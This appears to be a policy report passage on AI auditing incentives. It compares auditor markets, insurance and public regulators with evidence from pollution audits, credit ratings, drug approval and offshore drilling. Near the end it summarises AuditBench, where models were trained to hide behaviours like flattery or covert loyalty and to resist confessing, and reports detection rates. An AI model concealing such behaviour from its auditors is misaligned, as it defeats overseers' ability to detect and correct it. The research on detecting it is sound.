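Later research complicates this result. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) reexamined Fitch's growth and found that its link with higher ratings was sensitive to controls for industry characteristics. In *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021) found that S&P's and Moody's ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. Evidence from Japan is closer to the original finding. S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose after a local competitor won official recognition in the United States and weakened S&P's position, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). However, higher ratings are not necessarily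 less accurate.

Competition can also help. Becker and Milbourn cite a study that found insurance companies' ratings became more informative when a second agency entered the market, and research that found benefits from competition among analysts who forecast company earnings. Those analysts get their income indirectly from investors who use the forecasts, and they soon find out whether they were right. If developers paid the auditors of AI companies and the main danger was a rare catastrophe, the auditors' income would come from the companies they audit, and they would not soon find out whether they were right.

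AI auditors may find it even harder to stay independent than agencies that rate companies. An agency can rate a company from its published accounts, but an AI auditor needs access that only the developer can give. Similarly, sellers of complicated financial products such as bundles of mortgages could avoid a rating by withholding information. A large rating agency also has many clients, while a frontier AI auditor might depend on two. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake.

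### Assignment, pooled pay and rechecks

The Gujarat reform addressed the conflict of interest by no longer letting clients choose their auditors or pay them directly. Under a similar scheme for AI, a government would assign Larkspur an auditor and pay the auditor from a fund to which all frontier developers contributed. Larkspur could complain about an unfavorable report but could not dismiss the auditor or withhold its fee.

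Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced most of the parts together. They argue that each part depended on the others. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the rechecks. Without rechecks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and done no extra work, or secretly sold a good report to the plant. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had been too low to pay for the measurements.

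Some separate evidence supports linking pay to accuracy. When this began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. The researchers did not randomise this change, so something else could have contributed, but the timing suggests that the pay link had an effect. As with the vigilant incentive, pay depended on what the government learned about the auditor's work. But unlike that incentive, the Gujarat scheme cut auditors' pay for any inaccurate reading, including one that overstated pollution, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

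Rechecks would have to be more frequent for AI because auditors would have fewer clients. An auditor in Gujarat with 15 plants and a 20% chance of a recheck at each had a 96% chance of at least one recheck. With two clients, the chance would be only 36%. Since there are so few frontier developers, a government could repeat part of every audit instead of rechecking a random sample. The whole Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it produced benefits of $7,300. Rechecking a frontier model would cost much more, but missing a serious danger in one would also do much more harm than missing a violation at a plant.

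Random assignment for a single year would also be wasteful if an auditor needed months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may be better for complicated work such as financial auditing. A three-year term might suit AI companies. But it would give the auditor time to become friendly with the staff, and some psychologists doubt that people can remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome at least some of this bias.

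The main objection to government assignment is that it removes the reward that was supposed to drive innovation, because an auditor that invented a faster test could no longer win clients with it. A government could restore some competition by assigning more companies to auditors whose work held up in rechecks and by letting auditors keep the savings from cheaper methods. The auditors would then compete to satisfy the government instead of the developers. This gives up much of the auditor market's appeal to its advocates, because the government would need enough expertise to tell a good new method from a bad one.

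With a common fund, developers could no longer punish an individual auditor by refusing to pay. The smaller problem is that they could lobby together for lower contributions. If the fee fell below the cost of a proper audit, the system would begin to resemble the old one in Gujarat. A government would therefore need to raise the fee as audits became more expensive.

### Rotation, consulting bans and loss of licence

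Several other remedies would leave developers free to choose their auditors. One is compulsory rotation, which makes a company change auditors after a fixed number of years. This limits how much future income an auditor can expect from one client, and the new auditor may discover what the old one missed. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, but it did not make auditors honest, probably because the next plant also wanted a lenient auditor. Rotation might work better if the government chose the new auditor and rewarded it for finding the old one's mistakes. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets, supported compulsory rotation for financial auditors before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

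Congress restricted the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit, to stop clients from rewarding lenient auditors with profitable consulting contracts. Duflo and colleagues mention this reform but do not test it. The New York study indirectly supports the reform, because repair work gave testing stations a reason to please their customers even though the state fixed the price of the test. An AI auditor that also sold security advice or training data to Larkspur would have a similar reason to please it.

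A ban on consulting by auditors would be simple to enforce if it also covered their parent companies and subsidiaries. But specialists are scarce, and the ban could make auditing less attractive to those who can earn more by advising developers. The audit fee would also remain a source of pressure, because with only a few possible clients, it could be nearly all of an auditor's income.

The remaining threat is loss of the licence, a power New York has used. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 inspections of testing stations, some of them undercover, and every station had at least one. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 that year, yet stations with more competitors still passed more cars in the period Bennett and colleagues studied. Enforcement may have prevented worse cheating, but it did not eliminate the effect of competition.

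Taking away an auditor's licence would be harder if there were only a few auditors. If three auditors split the frontier developers evenly, closing one would leave about a third of the audits undone, so the government might hesitate even after a serious failure. It could make the threat more believable by using smaller penalties first, such as a fine or a ban on new clients, and by keeping enough inspectors of its own to take over audits temporarily.

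### How supporters of auditor markets reply

Supporters such as Hadfield and Freedman rely first on licensing, because the government could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence. But the auditors in Gujarat and New York had licences too. Licensing can exclude incompetent firms, but licensed firms will stay honest only if somebody is likely to discover a false report.

A second reply is that some people who use the audits will want them to be rigorous. Hadfield and Freedman point out that a developer facing a lawsuit would be in a stronger position if a licensed auditor had checked its work. Insurers could charge audited developers less, and large customers could refuse to buy from unaudited ones. This would produce better audits only if courts, insurers and customers can distinguish a strict audit from an easy one. If every licensed auditor's certificate gives the same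 legal protection, a developer has no reason to pay for a stricter audit.

Credit ratings show why it is hard to make users pay directly. Rating agencies used to charge the investors who relied on their ratings. Becker and Milbourn note that the companies being rated became the usual payers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Reports on AI companies would be at least as easy to copy. A government could solve this by paying for the audits itself or by requiring large customers to contribute.

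Reputation provides some protection. Duflo and colleagues mention evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even under Gujarat's old system, and they suggest that reputation may work better in markets with only a few auditors. Becker and Milbourn similarly find that reputation seems to work best in the ratings market when competition is modest. This supports having a few profitable AI auditors with a lot to lose. That argument differs from the claim that more competition improves quality, and a government may have to choose between them.

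Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) that external auditors have better incentives than a developer's own staff because they don't profit directly from developing AI faster and don't have to worry about slowing down their colleagues. Apollo Research acknowledged "some perverse incentives" among external auditors too, and said that auditors' recommendations needed a regulator's backing. It also recommended overlapping audits by several organisations, since one might catch what another had missed.

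Supporters can also argue that several auditors are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency, which is true if every auditor has to approve a model. A developer that can choose its auditor needs only one lenient one. Suppose there are five auditors, each with an independent 20% chance of being lenient. The chance that at least one is lenient is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and a developer that knows which one it is can hire it. If the government assigned an auditor at random, the chance of a lenient one would be 20%. If it assigned two and required both to approve, the chance that both were lenient would be 4%. Many auditors therefore protect the public much better when developers do not choose among them, as long as the auditors do not all become lenient for the same reason.

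Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that audits for catastrophic risks should be compulsory, while audits for ordinary harm to people and property could be voluntary. It says a competitive market suits the voluntary audits better, and leaves open whether there should be only one IVO. This is a considerable concession, because a single compulsory auditor would leave little of the original market.

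### Making insurers pay for mistakes

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes an alternative: requiring developers to buy liability insurance that pays people harmed by their AI systems. Insurers would assess the risks and have to pay the claims if they underestimated the danger, whereas an auditor that wrongly approves a model may lose a client or a licence later.

Suppose the law requires Larkspur to have $10 billion of insurance, and an insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would use up the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, so it charges somewhat more than that. If better safety work would halve the risk, the insurer can cut the price by about $50 million a year. Larkspur gains if the work costs less than that, and the insurer has a reason to check that it was done. The insurer can send its own experts or hire an auditor,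 who would then work for the insurer, which loses money if the audit is wrong.

In its comments on liability and insurance, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) says that liability automatically grows with the risk and leaves developers to choose their own safeguards. This could reduce overregulation, because Larkspur would not have to follow a rule that did nothing to reduce expected claims. Insurers may also fund precautions that no single client would pay for. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance, where making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood benefits from protecting them all. An insurer of several AI companies might similarly pay for safety research that they could all use.

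The insurance market is not ready for this role. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers often cannot see which AI models their clients use or whether the safeguards clients describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify clients' security. These problems mostly concern businesses that use AI, but an insurer of a frontier developer would face the same lack of information about more dangerous systems.

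Insurance also depends on the law making developers pay for harm. Noema explains that US developers are generally liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the harm. A new danger may have no established precaution, in which case an insurer would owe little after a disaster and have little reason to prevent it. Hadfield and Freedman also say that insurers cannot price the risk until governments set clear liability rules. Compulsory insurance would therefore need stricter liability to put the insurer's own money at risk.

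Auditors might still be necessary. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers cannot yet cover catastrophic AI risks because they lack a trusted outside assessment of them, which independent auditors could provide. If the developer chose the auditor, however, the insurer would be relying on an assessment with the original conflict of interest. Having the insurer choose would be safer, although insurers competing for a few huge clients might also be pressured to accept weak evidence. An insurer can collect premiums for many years before a rare disaster shows that they were too low.

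Developers could instead insure each other. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make AI companies share liability for each other's catastrophic failures, which might lead them to set up a mutual insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done. Each company would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals, and would understand their technology better than an ordinary insurer could. The arrangement suits a market with very few companies. But it could give them an excuse to exchange commercial secrets or agree to keep out new competitors, and they might all overlook a danger they shared.

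### Losses that no insurer can pay

The money available to pay claims limits how much incentive insurance creates for safety. If safety work reduces the yearly chance of a disaster by d, it prevents an average yearly loss of d·H, where H is the harm. When H is larger than L, an insurer that covers losses only up to L saves d·L, which is only L/H of the benefit.

In the Larkspur example, halving the risk reduces it by half a percentage point. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, that reduction is worth $5 billion a year to society but only $50 million a year to an insurer whose policy has a $10 billion limit. The insurer would ignore 99% of the benefit, and might correctly decide that safety work costing $100 million was not worth demanding. The same happens if the policy has no limit but the insurer would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion.

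AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that governments could increase the money available to cover a disaster by requiring developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them interest for taking the risk. If a disaster meets the bond's definition, investors lose some or all of their money, which goes toward covering the losses. Because the money is already in the fund, payment doesn't depend on an insurer's ability to pay. Investors would also have a reason to study the developer's safety work. But the fund is still limited, and the bond must precisely define a disaster that may be unlike any before it.

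CSIS proposes that the federal government cover catastrophic losses too large for private insurers. Trout (2024) would go further, requiring developers of the largest models to join a government scheme and pay risk-based fees. This would let the government adjust developers' incentives directly rather than through insurers. But Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

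A government could still base the fee on the full expected harm, including harm that nobody would be compensated for. In the Larkspur example, a fee that fell by $5 billion when the risk halved would give the company the right incentive. But this would remove most of the advantage of insurance, because the government would lose nothing extra by estimating the risk wrongly. It would again need inspectors or auditors who would be honest even though they would not have to pay for a disaster.

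## How government regulators err in both directions

In the race model, the government regulator is always competent and active, and it never eases off. A real agency could do better or worse. Using the earlier figures, which leave out harm to outsiders, a regulator that did nothing a quarter of the time in case A (where society wants safety) would still slightly outperform the auditor market. In case B (where the model favours speed), it would have to hold back about 94% of the time to do as well as the auditors. The comparison depends on how often real agencies lapse and whether they ease off when enforcement is pointless.

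### Inspectors who choose their targets

Evidence on whether agencies adjust comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where researchers also ran the auditor experiment. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants chosen at random rather than by the regulator.

Doubling the number of inspections only slightly raised the plants' compliance with the pollution limits. The results suggest that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants, because these visits, which were random, found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose for itself. It is also possible that inspections do not work.

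To separate the two explanations, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that has a rough idea of how dirty each plant is and sends inspectors wherever they will reduce pollution most. They estimated that half of the plants could expect less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest-looking plants might get ten. In their simulations, the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

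The threefold advantage depends on the assumption that the regulator was trying to reduce pollution as much as possible. Inspectors can also use their freedom to visit firms that pay bribes or to avoid firms with powerful friends. But random visits caught fewer extreme violators, a finding that does not depend on the model and suggests these inspectors mostly used their freedom well.

So a public regulator can adjust where it inspects. The same evidence gives less reason to think it would stop enforcing a rule that did no good. The inspectors left many plants alone because they could make only a limited number of visits, and an agency with more staff might have inspected them all.

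An agency could visit every frontier AI developer because there are only a handful, but it would still need to choose what to examine. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, releases 20 minor updates in a year and one model that is much better at biology. A rule requiring the same tests for all 21 would waste most of the inspectors' time, much as the random visits did in Gujarat.

A regulator needs good information to target its inspections well, and Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted. A dirty plant that looked clean could go more than a year without a visit. An AI regulator could similarly overlook a model that nobody suspected, so keeping some random checks would be sensible. Honest private audits could also help by supplying the kind of measurements that the Gujarat regulator lacked.

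### One standard for every disease

Drug approval offers a way to estimate whether an agency is too strict or too lax. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug, mostly on the basis of trials that compare patients who take it with patients who don't. By convention, a trial must be strict enough that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what this chance should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. The details below are from an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*

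The calculation puts a cost on each mistake. If the FDA approves an ineffective drug, patients suffer side effects for nothing. Montazerhodjat and Lo put this cost at 0.07 per patient, on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. If the FDA rejects an effective drug, patients go on suffering from the disease, so the cost is the disease's severity:

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

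The calculation gives years more weight when the disability is worse. Severity is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer but only 0.05 for prostate cancer, partly because good treatments for prostate cancer already exist. The calculation also includes harm during the trial, when some patients take a useless drug and everyone else waits for a drug that may work.

The FDA approves a drug if its trial result is above a cut-off. The cut-off that does the least expected harm is

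d/2 − ln(R)/d.

Here d is the gap between the average results of effective and ineffective drugs, measured in standard errors (the typical size of a trial's random error). R is the harm from rejecting an effective drug times the chance that a drug is effective, divided by the harm from approving an ineffective drug times the chance that a drug is ineffective. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume before the trial that a drug is equally likely to be effective or ineffective, so the two chances cancel out.

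If approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one are equally bad, the best cut-off for approval is halfway between the average trial results for ineffective and effective drugs. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting an effective drug is about ten times as bad as approving an ineffective one, so the best cut-off is lower, at 0.59 standard errors. An ineffective drug would exceed that by luck 28% of the time. For prostate cancer, approving an ineffective drug is the worse mistake, and the best cut-off is 2.25. The conventional cut-off is 1.96 for both cancers.

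| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug | Patients needed in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The final version by Isakov and colleagues gives similar ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

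The FDA's conventional 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. Those five include diabetes and chronic lung disease, and they account for about three quarters of all cases of the 25 diseases.

Given the costs in the working paper, a conventional pancreatic cancer trial that misses 10% of effective drugs has nearly twice the expected harm of the best trial.

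These results concern the FDA's statistical standard, not its actual decisions, in which officials also use their judgement. The agency has four programmes that speed up drugs for serious conditions, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no published evidence that these programmes use a different threshold. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs work. If 60% of drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the optimal chance of approving an ineffective one would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. A looser standard could lower the proportion of drugs that work by encouraging companies to test weaker ones.

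Using one number for all diseases explains why the FDA's standard is too strict for some diseases and too lax for five others. A private auditor who applied the same number would make the same errors. A common explanation for the FDA's caution is that officials get blamed only for approving bad drugs. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece, argues that newspapers report on people killed by a bad drug, while nobody can identify the people whom a rejected drug would have saved. This may be true, but it would make the FDA too strict for every disease, so it cannot explain why the standard is too lax for five of them.

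### What the calculation would need for AI

Wrongly blocking the release of an AI model deprives society of its benefits, and wrongly allowing it may cause a disaster. A more severe disease justifies a looser standard for drugs because it makes wrongly rejecting one more harmful, whereas a more severe potential disaster justifies a stricter standard for AI because it makes wrongly approving a model more harmful.

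Suppose Larkspur's new model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and blocking a harmless model would cost society $1 billion. A regulator runs a test whose results vary randomly, as in a drug trial, and uses the formula above to set the cut-off. The table shows how the best error rates depend on the size of the disaster and the quality of the test. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Gap between safe and dangerous models (d) | Cost of a disaster | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a harmless one |
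|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard errors | $10 billion | 23% | 1.2% |
| 3 standard errors | $1 trillion | 1.2% | 23% |
| 6 standard errors | $10 billion | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 6 standard errors | $1 trillion | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Two regulators who disagree about the size of the disaster would set very different standards if they used the weaker test, and each would think the other was making a serious mistake. The better test makes both kinds of error rare, whichever regulator is right. Improving the test can therefore reduce both underregulation and overregulation, even if nobody can settle how large the risk is.

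The real numbers for AI would be hard to fill in. Montazerhodjat and Lo could take the costs from national health statistics, but there are no statistics on AI catastrophes. They also knew how trial results vary from one group of patients to another, but nobody has tested a large sample of AI models known to be dangerous or harmless, so nobody knows how often a test for, say, help with biological weapons gives the wrong answer. The 1% chance of danger matters about as much as the cost, since a tenfold change in either has nearly the same effect on the cut-off.

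The drug calculation also adds up harm patient by patient, which makes sense when a mistake affects a known group and the FDA can later withdraw the drug. A catastrophe might be impossible to reverse, and an average of the harm would not show this.

A regulator that used even rough numbers would have to state its assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients could help decide how heavily to weigh each of the two mistakes, and that the board could later include doctors, companies and others. FDA officials would still make the final decisions. An equivalent board for AI would need to represent both the model's users and the people who might suffer in a disaster, because these could be completely different people.

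### The offshore drilling regulator

Public agencies can also fail by being too lax. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. The commission considered a change in the industry's safety culture most important, but also called for more effective government oversight.

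The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, was responsible for safety and also collected the government's income from oil leases and royalties. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the commission concluded that the agency had had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" since its creation in 1982. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that Bob Graham, one of the commission's two chairs, said revenue had consistently come before safety.

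The commission found large gaps in the rules. A crew can check that a well is sealed by lowering the pressure inside it and watching whether oil or gas flows in. The crew's misreading of this test was a major cause of the disaster, but MMS neither required the test nor explained how to do it. MMS also had no detailed requirements for testing the cement that seals a well. The companies decided many such matters without any review by the agency.

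The agency's funding stayed flat for two decades while deepwater drilling expanded dramatically, according to a summary of the commission's findings by ARCUS, an Arctic research organisation. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) describes a paper by the commission's staff that criticised the inspectors' outdated training, weak technical knowledge and closeness to the industry.

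This closeness is what people usually mean by capture, but it was only part of the problem. Even honest inspectors could not have enforced a test that no rule required, and better rules would not have been enough if the inspectors did not understand the technology. The commission also did not blame MMS alone.

After the disaster, the government broke up the agency. A new office under a different assistant secretary took over revenue collection, according to the US Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. The commission's chairs thought the separation did not go far enough, because the remaining divisions still reported to the same official. Process Instrumentation's *Oil spill commission calls for urgent overhaul of offshore drilling practices* reports that the commission also wanted oil companies to pay for their regulators through fees. These fees would create less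 of a conflict of interest than letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, because an oil company cannot take its fee to a more lenient regulator.

A government could easily have a similar conflict over AI if it wanted the tax revenue, the investment or a lead over foreign rivals. MMS is a good example of how a public regulator can go wrong, but it is famous because its failure ended in disaster, so it is not evidence of how often public regulators fail.

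### Why a regulator would bother to enforce the rules

In the race model, government inspectors do their job without reward. Alalawi and colleagues drop this assumption. Their regulators can be public agencies or private audit firms, and each compares what it would gain by enforcing the rules with what it would gain by doing nothing.

In the main example, enforcement costs a regulator 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs it another 0.5. If users adopt AI, the regulator receives funding of 4, for instance from a tax on sales. The table shows how much a regulator gains by enforcing the rules, assuming that all users would adopt AI under a good regulator.

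| What motivates the regulator | All developers are safe | All developers are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5 | −1 |
| A reward of 2 for each unsafe developer caught | −0.5 | 1 |
| Users who refuse AI if the regulator is lax | 3.5 | 3 |

In the first row, the regulator gets its funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so enforcement only adds costs. In the second row, the reward makes enforcement worthwhile only if more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers save 0.5 by skipping safety work but lose 1.5 if a regulator punishes them, so safety work is worthwhile only if more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. This creates the cycle described earlier.

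Averaged over a full cycle, a third of developers are unsafe. (The averages here follow from the model's equations and do not appear in the paper.) Doubling the punishment does not change this share, but it halves the average share of regulators who enforce the rules, from a third to a sixth, because developers need less watching. To halve the share of unsafe developers, a government would have to raise the reward from 2 to 3.5. Harsher penalties for AI companies may therefore do little for safety if regulators have no reason to act.

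The watchful users described earlier solve this problem, but only if the funding they bring is larger than the cost of enforcement.

A lax regulator can also hold back useful technology. If unsafe AI hurts its users and nobody enforces the rules, users in the model end up refusing all AI, so they lose its benefits just as they would under a ban. If enforcement is expensive, watchful users may also refuse AI that would have benefited them even if it was unsafe.

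Alalawi and colleagues suggest a public register of AI models and the checks on each one, to inform users better. Regulators could also publish their test plans before testing, which would make it harder to hide an unwelcome result.

However, users may be the wrong people to rely on for reducing catastrophic risk. A person who finds Larkspur's model useful has little reason to give it up because it might help a stranger make a weapon. Likewise, drivers did not choose their petrol based on how well MMS inspected oil rigs. If users do not care how good the regulator is, funding that grows with adoption gives the agency an incentive like the one MMS had, because it gains from the industry's growth whether or not the industry is safe.

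### Language models playing regulators

A follow-up paper, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), had language models play the same game. Three copies of one model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played the user, developer and regulator. The copies could not talk to each other, and each game lasted either one round or ten. The researchers varied the cost of enforcement and the reward for catching unsafe developers.

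The results depended heavily on the language model. In single games, making users' trust conditional on the regulator's reputation led GPT-4o to choose trust, enforcement and safe development more often, even when enforcement was expensive. The same change had the opposite effect with Mistral Large, where users mostly refused AI, developers built unsafely and regulators did nothing.

In the repeated games, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so over the ten rounds, while its users stayed distrustful. Mistral Large's players became less cooperative at first and then recovered. The researchers also gave the players personalities, such as a strict regulator or a risk-taking developer, but most of these games ended without trust, enforcement or safety.

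GPT-4o's regulators tended to enforce the rules more when the reward was higher, as the theory predicts, but they also enforced them fairly often when the theory predicted they would not. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that the models were partly repeating attitudes from their training data, and they note that language models can struggle with this kind of mathematics. Two language models gave opposite answers to the same question, so the experiment is very weak evidence about how human officials would behave. It is more useful as a warning against letting such models design or run regulation.

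### Errors of design and errors of public bodies

A government could avoid many of these errors without handing the work to private auditors. It could vary its standards with the size of the possible harm, in line with the drug calculation. It could pay for inspections with compulsory fees that rise as the industry grows, and keep revenue collection out of the safety agency. It could also let inspectors decide where to look, with some random checks in case they are wrong.

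An agency whose only penalty was a ban would probably ignore a minor fault at Larkspur, just as a government might hesitate to close one of a few auditors. If the agency could also set a deadline for repairs, impose a fine or limit the number of customers, it could respond to minor faults without blocking a useful product.

Other weaknesses are harder to remove from a public body. Politicians control its budget and powers, and they may want the industry to grow for their own reasons. Its officials will usually get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for benefits they delayed. An auditor market would only partly reduce these problems, because a government would still oversee it.

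The clearest difference from private auditors is that a public agency can keep making the same mistake for a long time. The US Minerals Management Service had conflicting duties for 28 years before the government separated them. In a well-designed auditor market, an auditor whose checks achieved nothing would lose money or its licence, whereas an agency in the same position would keep its budget.

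A legislature could put some of this pressure on an agency by making each requirement expire after a few years unless the agency showed that the requirement had improved companies' behaviour. But as with auditors who give up, a requirement might fail only because the tools were too weak, so the agency would first need to find out whether better tools would work.

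## What a government must be able to detect, and the staff and access this takes

Bova et al. call government monitoring essential to an auditor market, but in their model it never fails. A real government would find only some of the careless companies that auditors miss. Imperfect detection raises the price of good audits and can make the scheme unworkable.

### The discovery rate

The discovery rate, m, is the chance that the government finds out when an auditor has missed something. This report adds m to the model of Bova et al., who in effect set it at 1. As before, g is the government's payment per company, a good audit costs 1 more than a token one, and the government takes the payment back when it discovers a miss.

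Suppose companies are conditional, meaning that they do their safety work only if their auditor is good. A good auditor then has nothing to miss, so it keeps its pay and nets g − 1. A bad auditor misses its careless clients but loses its pay only if the government finds out, so it keeps g(1 − m) on average. Good auditing is the better business when

g − 1 > g(1 − m),

which simplifies to g > 1/m.

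There is also an upper limit on g, above which auditors keep checking companies that they cannot deter. When companies are always careless, a good auditor catches both competitors with probability p_h² and is then certain to keep its pay. If it misses one, it keeps its pay with probability 1 − m. It therefore earns g·m·p_h² − 1 more than a bad auditor, so it stops checking when g is below 1/(m·p_h²). With a detection rate of 0.6, this limit is about 2.8/m.

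The last column applies the lower limit to Larkspur, the hypothetical developer whose thorough audit costs $10 million more than a token one.

| Discovery rate (m) | Lowest workable payment | Highest | Lowest for Larkspur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | $10 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.6 | $20 million |
| 0.1 | 10 | 28 | $100 million |
| 0.01 | 100 | 278 | $1 billion |
| 0 | none | none | none |

A government that discovers half of auditors' misses has to pay them twice as much as one that discovers them all. The extra money only gives the auditor enough to lose and doesn't buy any more checking. If the government discovers no misses (m = 0), the payment becomes a flat subsidy, which gives auditors no reason to audit well.

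A fine could replace some of the payment. If the government takes back g and also charges a fine F, the total, g + F, must exceed 1/m. With a payment of 1.2 and a discovery rate of 0.1, the fine would have to exceed 8.8, or $88 million for Larkspur's auditor. Few audit firms could pay that, and any amount beyond what would bankrupt a firm adds no deterrence.

The government also has to know its own discovery rate, m. A payment of 3 works only if m is between 0.33 and about 0.93. If m is really 0.2, auditors take the money and do token audits, and the government may not realise this for years because it discovers so little.

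If the government wrongly takes back a good auditor's pay with probability f, the lowest payment rises to 1/(m − f). For example, when m is 0.5, an f of 0.1 raises the lowest payment from 2 to 2.5. If the government accused good and bad auditors equally often, it could not motivate either group, however many auditors it punished.

### When only a disaster reveals a miss

If the government learns of misses only from AI incidents, and the only incident is the disaster itself, m cannot be higher than the chance of a disaster.

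In case A (a speed gain of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 60%), that would still be enough. The discovery rate, m, would be 0.6 and the lowest payment 1.67. This is because the model's dilemma zone contains only large risks. Once harm to outsiders counts, even a 1% risk can justify safety work, and m is then at most 0.01. The government would have to pay Larkspur's auditor $1 billion, and 99 out of 100 token audits would still go unpunished. Taking back the auditor's pay is therefore weakest against rare and enormous harms, for which governments most need good audits. The auditor may also have closed by the time of the disaster, or the government may have more urgent work than recovering its money.

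A government that wants to find misses earlier can repeat the auditors' tests. If it repeats a share q of the audits, and its own testers find a serious fault with probability d, then m = q·d. With q = 20%, the share of readings that engineers repeated in the Gujarat pollution experiment, and d = 60%, m is 0.12 and the lowest payment is 8.3. Repeating every audit would raise m to 0.6, but retesting could not raise it further without better testers. So a government that relies on retesting and cannot find dangerous faults itself cannot use this incentive to make auditors find them.

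Reports from developers and their employees can also help. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments require developers to report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and that they protect employees who report wrongdoing. An employee could reveal that Larkspur skipped its biology tests even if no outside tester could find the resulting fault. If retesting and tips each independently uncovered half of all misses, m would be 0.75.

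### How often testers find a hidden fault

Nobody knows d for real catastrophic dangers, but researchers can measure it for faults they put into a model themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Some models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from invented documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

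The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each target, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right. The researchers ran 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
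| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

If a government's testers did this well on every audit, the lowest workable payment would be about 2.8 with ordinary chat and 1.7 with the best tool.

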